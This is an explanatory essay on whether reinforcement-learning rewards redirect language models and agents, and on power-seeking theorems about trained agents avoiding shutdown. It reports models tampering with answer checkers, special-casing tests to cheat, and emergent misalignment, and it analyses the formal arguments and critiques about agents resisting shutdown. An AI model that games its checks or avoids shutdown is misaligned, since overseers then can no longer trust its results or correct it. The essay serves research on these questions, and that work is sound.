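Developers also train language models with rewards, but they start from a network that already has strong tendencies. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the same weights. All of a developer's runs usually start with the same tendencies, so training on a permuted reward has to overcome them before the run ends.

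### How a group of answers becomes an update

In recent work on reasoning, the reward usually comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on a program. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A popular algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) set out in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. The model samples a group of answers to one question, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

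Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

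Suppose a designer swaps the rewards for right and wrong answers. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. The formula is symmetric between the two rewards. If the swap doesn't reverse the model's behavior, the most likely cause is the pretrained model.

If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. This makes rare behaviour hard to reach. If the model shows the rewarded behaviour in one answer out of a thousand, about one group in 125 contains an example. At one in a million, about one group in 125,000 does. An agent that never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge also fails to find rewarded behaviour, but what a language model finds depends on its pretraining.

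### Rewards for right, wrong and random answers

The nearest thing to a test with permuted rewards is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained several models on maths questions with five different rewards and tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, solved 49.4 per cent of them.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain (points) | Accuracy afterwards |
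|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the true answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect | it matches that common answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 | 63.2% |

The models gave more right answers than wrong ones after every kind of training, even when only wrong answers were rewarded. Moving the reward from the set of right answers (A) to the set of wrong answers (B) therefore did not make answers in B outnumber those in A.

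However, the incorrect reward is not an exact swap, because it rewarded one particular wrong answer to each question rather than any wrong answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, so the reward still strengthened largely sound reasoning. The model also had to finish its working and state an answer to receive any reward.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) swapped the rewards exactly, giving 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one. They used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with the correct reward and got worse quickly with the inverted one, so the swap did reverse the direction of learning. But with only two outcomes, n is 1, and the theorem would guarantee no more than an even split.

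The random reward is not a permutation of the correct one either. Its average is the same for every answer, as with a constant reward, so any systematic effect of training on it must come from the rest of the process. A constant reward had no effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the formula implies, but rewards assigned by coin toss differ within a group, and these differences are enough to change the weights.

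Other models responded differently to the same rewards. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one clearly raised accuracy. The OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with the correct reward, and one fine-tuned version got worse with the format or incorrect reward. With the spurious rewards, Meta's Llama3 models gained little accuracy or lost some. Accuracy therefore depended much more on what was rewarded for OLMo2 than for Qwen2.5-Math.

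### Explanations for the random-reward gains

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did before this training. It wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the others. Training made the model write code more often, and with random rewards code eventually appeared in 95.6 per cent of answers. Forcing the model to begin by proposing to use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4 per cent without this training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

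A random reward could favour an existing habit because of clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO. The algorithm stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction. If that fraction is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Common tokens can therefore gain more. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a robust improvement. They first proposed this mechanism as a hypothesis, and a 2026 revision of the paper presents it as the explanation.

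Chen, Li and colleagues disagree. They derived a limit on the size of the clipping effect and concluded that it cannot provide a meaningful learning signal. They found that clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also observed gains from random rewards in Llama models and in the reasoning model QwQ. Their explanation is that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce, so training on them does it less harm.

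Wu and colleagues argue that the test questions had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none. On the generated arithmetic problems, random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Shao and colleagues' own results are also consistent with leakage. On the 2025 AIME, which was held too late to be in any of the models' training data, the rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

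*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Part of the gain may also be an artefact of a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the official chat template, and that much of its apparent improvement only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that, to show a gain in reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

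Leakage cannot explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found such gains on synthetic problems. They compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add more task-focused data. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in sixteen runs each. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5.

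One run, which rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, accounts for almost all of the 4.5-point average gain. The other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. With answers from the later checkpoint, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, and no single run dominated. A random reward can therefore change a model greatly in one run and hardly at all in another. The retargetability conditions use the average over runs, so the best run is weak evidence about whether they hold.

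The starting model also affects how well a correct reward works. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems. With the same correct reward, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other 55 per cent. Checkpoints from early in pretraining barely improved. Training would probably change such an early checkpoint little, however the rewards were permuted among the answers.

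*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, considers the cause still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. However, all the explanations involve a bias in the pretrained model. The flip condition fails only where an informative reward can't overcome that bias, and such a reward could overcome it on Wu and colleagues' clean arithmetic problems.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

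How far a reward can move a model depends partly on whether training can produce behaviour that the model did not already show. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of success in k independent attempts is

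1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves each problem on 1 per cent of attempts has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent. A model that always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the others scores 60 per cent on both. Training that turned the first model into the second would help most users greatly, but the model would solve fewer problems when given many attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. They read some of the successful answers to very hard questions and found that most contained valid reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. They concluded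 that this training made the model more likely to use reasoning paths it already had, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could add new ones.

On this view, a reward can redirect a language model only among behaviours it already samples at a realistic rate. A permutation that moves the reward to a behaviour outside this set would not change what the model does.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. If one of eight sampled answers to a problem is correct, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 1. Further updates on that problem can barely raise it, but they can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In their experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 epochs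 (passes through the questions) raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

They also found that early in training the model became able to solve some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they updated only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the base model. GRPO would make no update in this case, because it subtracts the group average from each reward and all eight rewards are equal. Their setup scores wrong answers −1 and doesn't subtract the average, so training can make each sampled failure less likely and leave more probability for other answers.

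A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256, so some of the newly solved problems may be ones that it could occasionally solve before. The difference between a new ability and an improved one is also partly a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the separate steps of a task until the model can combine them into solutions it did not produce before. For a problem that needs ten steps, raising the model's success rate on each step from 50 to 90 per cent raises its success rate on the whole problem from about 0.1 to 35 per cent.

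Longer training sometimes produces abrupt gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models from two families made almost no progress for a long period and then rapidly learned to solve programming tasks, and interprets this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by contrast, extending one run caused a sharp drop in programming scores. The researchers restored progress by resetting the optimiser and the reference policy, which is an earlier copy of the model. Training penalises the model for moving too far from this copy.

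*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with teacher guidance on problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability, which raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Such results show that the base model's pass@256 is not a fixed ceiling, though ordinary training may still mostly sharpen what the base model can already do. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the distribution of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that the limit depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

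The same factors determine how many reward permutations can flip a model's behaviour. A teacher can increase that number, as Go-Explore's archive did for games. But if the teacher's examples change whenever the reward does, an experiment no longer isolates the effect of the reward.

### The same reward in a different context

Even when a reward clearly changes a model's behaviour in training, its behaviour afterwards can depend on the prompts and data used with that reward. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt explicitly asks for or permits behaviour the developer doesn't want. The model learns to behave that way when the prompt includes this instruction, and the developer later leaves the instruction out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the model's normal range of prompts.

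*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests this method with reinforcement learning. The model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression, but it could also pass by tampering with the code that checked its answer. Earning the reward this way, without doing the task, is called reward hacking. During training with an inoculation prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B used the loophole almost 100 per cent of the time. When the experimenters removed the prompt at test time, the hacking almost disappeared.

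The reward therefore controlled the models' behavior in one context and had little influence in another. Suppose A is the set of episodes with hacking and B is the set without it. Then P(A | θ) is close to 1 if the test prompts include the extra instruction and close to 0 if they don't. Whether swapping the reward flips the outcome depends on which prompts the definitions of A and B assume.

A model that behaves well by default may still have learned the unwanted behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained models on insecure code, which can cause bad behaviour on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. During training, they told the models to be malicious and evil. The models then behaved normally with ordinary prompts, but telling them they were evil easily brought the bad behaviour back. Telling them they wrote insecure code, or even secure code, also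 brought it back to some degree.

Training on correctly labelled answers can also produce unintended behaviour. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28 per cent of its answers. They then trained the model on only the honest answers, with the instruction to cheat removed. After this training, it cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

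The reasoning that preceded the honest answers appears to explain the result. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. Training strengthened this reasoning along with the answers, which fits Turner's view that reward reinforces whatever produced the behaviour. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, training on honest answers reduced cheating. They did not test training on the answers without the reasoning, so they did not measure how much the reasoning contributed.

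This was supervised fine-tuning on 146 examples, not reinforcement learning, and involved no change of reward, but labels and context both affected cheating. With the instruction removed, training on cheating answers increased cheating more than training on honest ones did, as expected. However, removing the instruction raised cheating by enough to outweigh the effect of the labels. The same honest data increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1, which had cheated often from the start. Another post that Azarbal worked on describes the reverse arrangement for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and is then trained on them with more permissive prompts.

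Researchers also worry that a model that learns to exploit its reward will misbehave more widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. Neither this model nor a comparison model trained on examples without hacking gave any misaligned answers on the paper's main measure. However, an internal feature associated with a toxic persona was more active in the model trained on hacking, which the paper describes as a possible early warning. This is weak evidence that the effects of a flawed reward on one task spread to others, especially because the model learned from recorded examples instead of finding the hacks itself.

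### Rewards that do redirect a model

Rewards can change behaviour quickly if the model already produces the target behaviour fairly often. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any answer containing the word "python", it wrote code in more than 99 per cent of its answers after 20 training steps. It had written code in 65 per cent before this training, so the reward strengthened an existing majority rather than reversing one.

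Qwen2.5-7B is a harder case because it originally favoured the less accurate approach. It wrote code in 92.2 per cent of its answers, but only 39.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 61.5 per cent of its answers without code. Rewarding correct answers made it use code less. Averaged over the rewards that successfully changed its approach, 93.9 per cent of its gain came from questions on which it switched from code to ordinary language. Training could change this strong habit because answers without code were still common enough to be sampled. If 7.8 per cent of answers contain no code, nearly half of all groups of eight include at least one such answer.

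The "python" reward would have much less effect on a model that never writes code. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B wrote none in their answers to MATH-500. Unless "python" turned up in an answer during training, every answer would score zero and the weights would stay the same. Similarly, *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce a hack cannot learn to exploit it. It also notes that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers had primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

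A fuller test of retargetability could take several behaviours that a pretrained model already samples and reward them one at a time. One of these behaviours would end the task early, preventing the others. The experimenters would need to use the same test prompts throughout and could repeat the test with behaviours that the model rarely samples.

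## Extending the power-seeking theorems to trained agents: proofs and objections

Experiments can show how particular agents respond to particular rewards, but they cannot cover every environment, and developers would prefer to know whether a capable agent resists shutdown before they run it. A proof could cover untested cases, provided that its assumptions fit trained agents. Turner's attempt at such a proof compares training on one reward with training on permutations of that reward. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind start from a single training run and count the goals that an agent could have learned from it.

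### Turner's criterion for trained policies

Turner's first criterion for trained policies predates the 2022 paper. Suppose that B contains n copies of A, and that a swap φᵢ turns A into each copy, just as swapping death with the cherry turns one outcome into the other. Let f(X | u) be the probability that training on the utility function u produces a policy that ends up in X, averaged over the chance elements of training. The criterion requires, for every u and every swap,

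f(A | u) ≤ f(φᵢ·A | φᵢ·u)

When the reward moves from A to one of its copies, the copy must become at least as likely as A was before. A training process that meets this criterion has the n-fold tendency towards B.

A symmetric learner meets the criterion with equality, but a learner biased towards B can meet it too. The proof is the same as for symmetric learners, except that the two equalities in the chain become "≥". The second inequality comes from applying the criterion to φ·u. So B's lead after the swap is still at least as large as A's lead before it.

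The criterion is stricter than the flip condition. Suppose that 70 per cent of trained agents run into the ghost when death has the highest reward, and that 60 per cent reach the cherry after the swap, because the cherry is harder to find. The swap flips the majority but does not meet the criterion.

In Turner's example of how the criterion can fail, an agent has a trillion actions. Two of them lead right, and the rest are split equally between up and down. An agent that tries a million actions at random has about two chances in a million of going right, so if a designer moves the reward from "down" to "right", the agent will almost certainly not find it. Turner still expected the criterion to hold for many rewards and training set-ups, and suggested that researchers could test it in simulation. In Minecraft, they could reward agents for finishing in one part of the map, then swap the rewards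 of different parts. Turner added that if training did not retarget easily between reasonable objectives, any tendency to seek power would have to come from somewhere else.

Turner and Tadepalli's later speculation about internal goals adds a reason to expect capable agents to be retargetable. They compare changing the reward to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would change that person's priorities. Retargeting then requires the new reward to change the agent's goal and the new goal to change its behaviour, and the second change may not follow from the first. If one reward teaches Pac-Man to value the ghost, and the swapped reward teaches him to value the corridor where the ghost waits, his goal has changed but he still dies.

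### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, replace the step from reward to goal with an assumption. They suppose that training on a reward function θ* gives the agent a goal, which they represent as another reward function θ. The two need not be the same, but the agent's behaviour in training limits what θ can be. Let a(s) be the action that the trained agent takes in state s. The training-compatible goal set is

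G = {θ : a(s) has the highest expected return under θ, for every state s visited in training}

For the standard CoinRun levels, G contains goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one member of G uniformly at random.

They then place the agent in a state, s_new, that it never visited in training. One action always leads to a terminal shutdown state, which is also new to the agent. A contains only this action, and B contains all the others. No reward is negative. The agent can collect the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly.

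A state is recurrent if some policy is certain to bring the agent back to it. For a recurrent state r that the agent can be sure of reaching from s_new, the discounted visit count is

V = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · 1(sₜ = r)], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here 1(sₜ = r) is 1 if the agent is in r at step t and 0 otherwise, and t = 1 is the step at which it could have shut down instead. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The theorem counts the recurrent states for which V is greater than 1.

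Suppose a goal makes shutdown optimal. Let T be the reward of the shutdown state and R the reward of one such recurrent state. Going to the recurrent state and revisiting it is worth at least R · V, so T must be at least R · V and therefore greater than R. If we swap the two rewards, the recurrent state is worth at least T · V, which is more than T, while shutdown is worth only R. Shutdown is then no longer optimal, as the flip condition requires.

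Each swap also gives a different recurrent state the highest reward among those that the theorem counts, so no two swaps lead to the same goal. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit, ignoring ties. The argument fails if every reward the agent can reach is zero, because the swap then changes nothing. The theorem has to exclude such goals, as the earlier results exclude the all-zero reward function.

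### An example with three rooms

Suppose the agent can either shut down or enter one of three rooms, where it can stay forever. Each room is a recurrent state with V = 1/(1 − γ), so n is 3 and the guaranteed share is 75 per cent. If γ is 0.9, V is 10, and a room is better than shutdown whenever its reward is more than a tenth of the shutdown reward. With rewards of 100, 3, 2 and 1, shutdown is optimal only when its reward is 100. That happens in 6 of the 24 arrangements, so the agent avoids shutdown in exactly 75 per cent of them.

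More distant rooms require a more patient agent. If the agent first reaches a room five steps after it could have shut down, V is γ⁵/(1 − γ). This is greater than 1 when

γ⁵ + γ > 1

so γ must exceed about 0.755. For a delay of 20 steps the threshold is about 0.894, and for 100 steps about 0.967. If one of the three rooms is 20 steps away and γ is 0.85, the theorem counts only the other two, and the guaranteed share falls to two thirds.

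### The assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions and invite others to relax them:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot return from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The proof also requires the agent to act optimally for its goal in a situation it has never encountered and to discount later rewards by the same γ.

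Excluding negative rewards can determine the result. The table shows how often shutdown is optimal in the three-room example when γ is 0.9.

| Rewards to arrange | Arrangements favouring shutdown | Share avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 3, 2, 1 | 6 of 24 | 75% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 of 24 | 100% |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | 24 of 24 | 0% |

Adding 5 to every reward in the last row gives the rewards in the second row and reverses the result, because an agent does better to stop when every step brings a negative reward and to continue when every step brings a positive one. In Turner and colleagues' 2021 model, shutdown is instead a state that loops back to itself and gives a reward on every step, like any other state. With that convention, the share would be 75 per cent in all three rows. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an agent values being shut down as a single event or as a lasting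 condition, which the mathematics cannot determine.

The random draw raises a small problem and a large one. The small one is that a uniform draw from G is impossible, because doubling every reward in a compatible goal gives another compatible goal, so the rewards have no upper limit. Capping the rewards solves this.

The main problem is that the draw changes what the theorem is about. In Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, f takes a training reward and returns the behaviour of the agents trained on it. In Krakovna and Kramar's, f takes a goal and returns the choice of an agent that pursues that goal optimally. Every goal in the orbit could have come from the same training run on the same reward, so the theorem establishes that an optimal agent is retargetable through its goal, but not that training is retargetable through its reward.

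This has the advantage that it makes sense to count different arrangements of the rewards of unvisited states separately. Rearranging these rewards does not change training, but as possible goals the arrangements describe agents that would behave differently in the new situation.

But the result then depends on how training selects among compatible goals, and the consistent preferences of the CoinRun agents and of Brown and Young's agents are evidence that it doesn't select uniformly. A network's inductive bias might favour avoiding shutdown or accepting it. With three rooms, shutdown could become the more likely choice if training were more than three times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as to produce any of its swapped versions.

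### Whether the swapped goals fit the training data

The proof also needs every swapped goal to remain in G, which is the second condition for n-fold retargetability. A goal belongs to G only if it makes the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and that can depend on rewards the agent passed up. Krakovna and Kramar consider the condition trivial because a swap between unvisited states does not alter any reward the agent received in training, but such a swap can alter the rewards it passed up.

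Suppose that in training the agent always walks from its starting state to an exit that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. It never opens the door to s_new, where it could shut down for a reward of 4 or stay in one of three rooms that give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 per step. Let γ be 0.9, and let s_new itself give no reward. At s_new, shutdown is optimal because it is worth 4 and the best room is worth only 3. From the starting state, opening the door is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, less than the 10 from the exit. Ignoring the door is therefore optimal, so this goal belongs to G.

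Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any room makes staying in that room worth 40 and opening the door worth 36. An agent with this goal would have opened the door in training, so the swapped goal is not in G. If the other rewards stay fixed, only 6 of the 24 arrangements of these four rewards are compatible with the agent's behaviour, and all six favour shutdown.

The agent in this example cannot return from s_new to the states it visited in training, so the example meets the theorem's stated assumption. But the proof also requires that no route lead from the visited states to the unvisited states whose rewards it swaps. Instead of adding this assumption, one could define G more narrowly, so that it compares only the actions the agent tried in training.

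The extra assumption is natural for separate game levels, because a player cannot walk from a level with the coin at the end into one with the coin elsewhere. It is harder to accept for an agent that works in one connected world, where a chance to avoid shutdown may be a few steps from its ordinary tasks. In such a world, the agent's past behavior rules out some of the goals that would make it avoid shutdown, because an optimal agent with one of those goals would already have acted on it.

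### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Turner's 2022 essay on reward raises a more basic objection, that training need not make reward the agent's goal. Someone who enjoys pizza with friends becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to it, such as "the shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts are about reward, so few of the strengthened habits are either. Turner also argues that selecting for agents that get high reward need not produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet people don't usually aim at fitness. If a robot always puts away trash in a blue room, training selects for reaching blue walls as much as for getting reward.

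Turner also thinks that convergence proofs don't show that real agents will learn an optimal policy. The proofs guarantee one only if the agent explores thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

The writer Gwern disagreed with the essay, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to it. Turner has since conceded that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen any tendency to think about it. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not turn a model into an agent that values the reward signal for its own sake. A model can exploit a badly specified task, for example by writing the expected test answers into its program, without caring about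 the signal.

This dispute does not undermine the 2022 theorem, because the theorem is about behaviour, and a different reward could still change behaviour by strengthening different routines. An agent that does not have reward as its goal could also still seek power. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner shaped the essay, remarked that an AI would probably want to control its reward button, if only to stop people from changing its values.

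Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is more vulnerable because it requires the agent to have a goal, even if that goal differs from the training reward. The maze-solving mouse sometimes sought the cheese and sometimes the corner, depending on the layout. If no single reward function makes an agent's behaviour optimal throughout training, G is empty and there are no reward functions to count.

However, the behavioural reading does not predict how an agent will act in situations where nobody has observed it. Turner and Tadepalli's speculation about inner goals would allow such predictions, because an agent that pursues the same goal everywhere is predictable in new situations. Anyone who drops the inner goal to avoid Turner's objection needs another reason to expect the same behaviour outside training.

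Turner has become critical of the theorems too. When presenting the 2022 paper, Turner wrote that the 2021 paper had strongly made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target, and that the newer paper did so less. Turner thought only the newer paper had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training. Turner later agreed with a critic that thinking about optimal policies at all had been misguided, and called ignoring this advice a serious error, but still thought the theorems showed something interesting about agents with internal utility functions.

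In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner argued that there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without being prompted to carry out a large-scale task. Turner worried instead about people building agents from such models and giving them large projects, competitive pressure to automate decisions, and misuse by states.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

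Even a proof that trained agents avoid shutdown would not establish that they would take control from humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The third claim does not follow from the first. For example, more money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but Thorstad, who also cares about fairness and other people, would not necessarily rob a bank to get it.

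The theorems support at most the second claim, and only for modest kinds of power. In Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, B contains every action except shutdown, such as walking into the next room or sitting still. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that they offer little argument for this, and cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

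Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, defends the idea of convergent power-seeking in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* but makes a similar distinction. Suppose several friends who like the same pizza are each willing to accept whatever topping another suggests. Each can bring about any outcome, so all of them have absolute power over the order at once. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, but leaves open exactly when seeking it requires disempowering others.

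Some power-seeking in the theorems' sense would be welcome. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a robotic cartographer whose owners would want it to protect itself from deactivation.

### What designers choose and what agents understand

In a 2024 paper, Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design agents. Most permutations of a sensible reward may be terrible, but that shows only that designers should use some judgement. Thorstad considers the 2022 speculation about inner goals a conjecture that goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument.

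A carefully chosen reward for shutdown has no effect if the agent never faces a choice about shutdown in training. In this case, Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is more useful than a count of training rewards, because it covers what else the agent might have learned even when the training reward is well chosen.

Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, in effect disputes the random draw. A person choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her may value the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more permutations of these values that favour a crime, but barely raises the chance that a decent person commits one. Thorstad expects a capable agent with reasonable training to learn values in a similar way. GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research when asked to imagine itself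 as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible.

That answer is some evidence against a uniform draw, because the model went beyond the literal goal in a sensible direction. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the model was only describing what it would do and had nothing to gain from the other answer. In Azarbal's experiment, GPT-4o learned to cheat more on programming tests even from honest examples. Thorstad also accepts that training can misgeneralise. The disagreement is about how far misgeneralisation is likely to go in capable systems, which neither an orbit count nor a conversation with a model can measure.

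### Dreamland

Thorstad's most direct challenge to the counting argument is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there.

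Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them accordingly, then the number of states poorly predicts its choice, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing.

To illustrate the second half of the dilemma, suppose a very patient agent can settle in any of 96 Dreamland states or any of four states elsewhere. If all 100 states have different rewards, the best state is in Dreamland in 96 per cent of the ways to assign those rewards to states. If the Dreamland states always share one reward and the other four states each have a different one, Dreamland is best in only 20 per cent. The environment is the same in both cases, but the Dreamland states differ in reward only in the first.

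For trained networks, the second case is probably more realistic, because a network applies what it learns in one state to similar states. The theorem still holds, but if a goal has to assign the same reward to all Dreamland states, most permutations fall outside the allowed set Θ, and n has to be recounted using only those that remain. Likewise, a thousand ways of staying active count as a thousand alternatives only if the agent's goals can assign them different rewards.

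### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney removes some of the earlier theorems' assumptions about environments and rewards. The agents maximise expected utility in a decision tree, and their utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. Given two positions, such an agent is more likely to choose the one from which it can bring about every outcome available from the other and at least one more. But in many pairs, neither position offers everything the other does and more.

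Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two abilities. With the first, it can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
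| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please favours eliminating, because it wants protection from the one bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please favours boosting, because it wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Permuting either agent's utilities doesn't change its preference, so one whole orbit favours eliminating, the other favours boosting, and there is no orbit-level tendency in either direction. Tarsney proves that, without further assumptions about the distribution of goals, no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict which of two positions such agents are more likely to choose.

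Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents with many powerful rivals. Near-absolute power is useful for nearly any goal, because an agent that has it can bring about nearly any outcome. When an agent has many powerful rivals, seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent may want.

Tarsney allows that real AI systems may turn out to be well aligned and does not claim that their goals are random, but notes that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair reply to critics who demand precise predictions, but there must still be some reason to put the chance anywhere near 50 per cent.

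### One reward and its orbit

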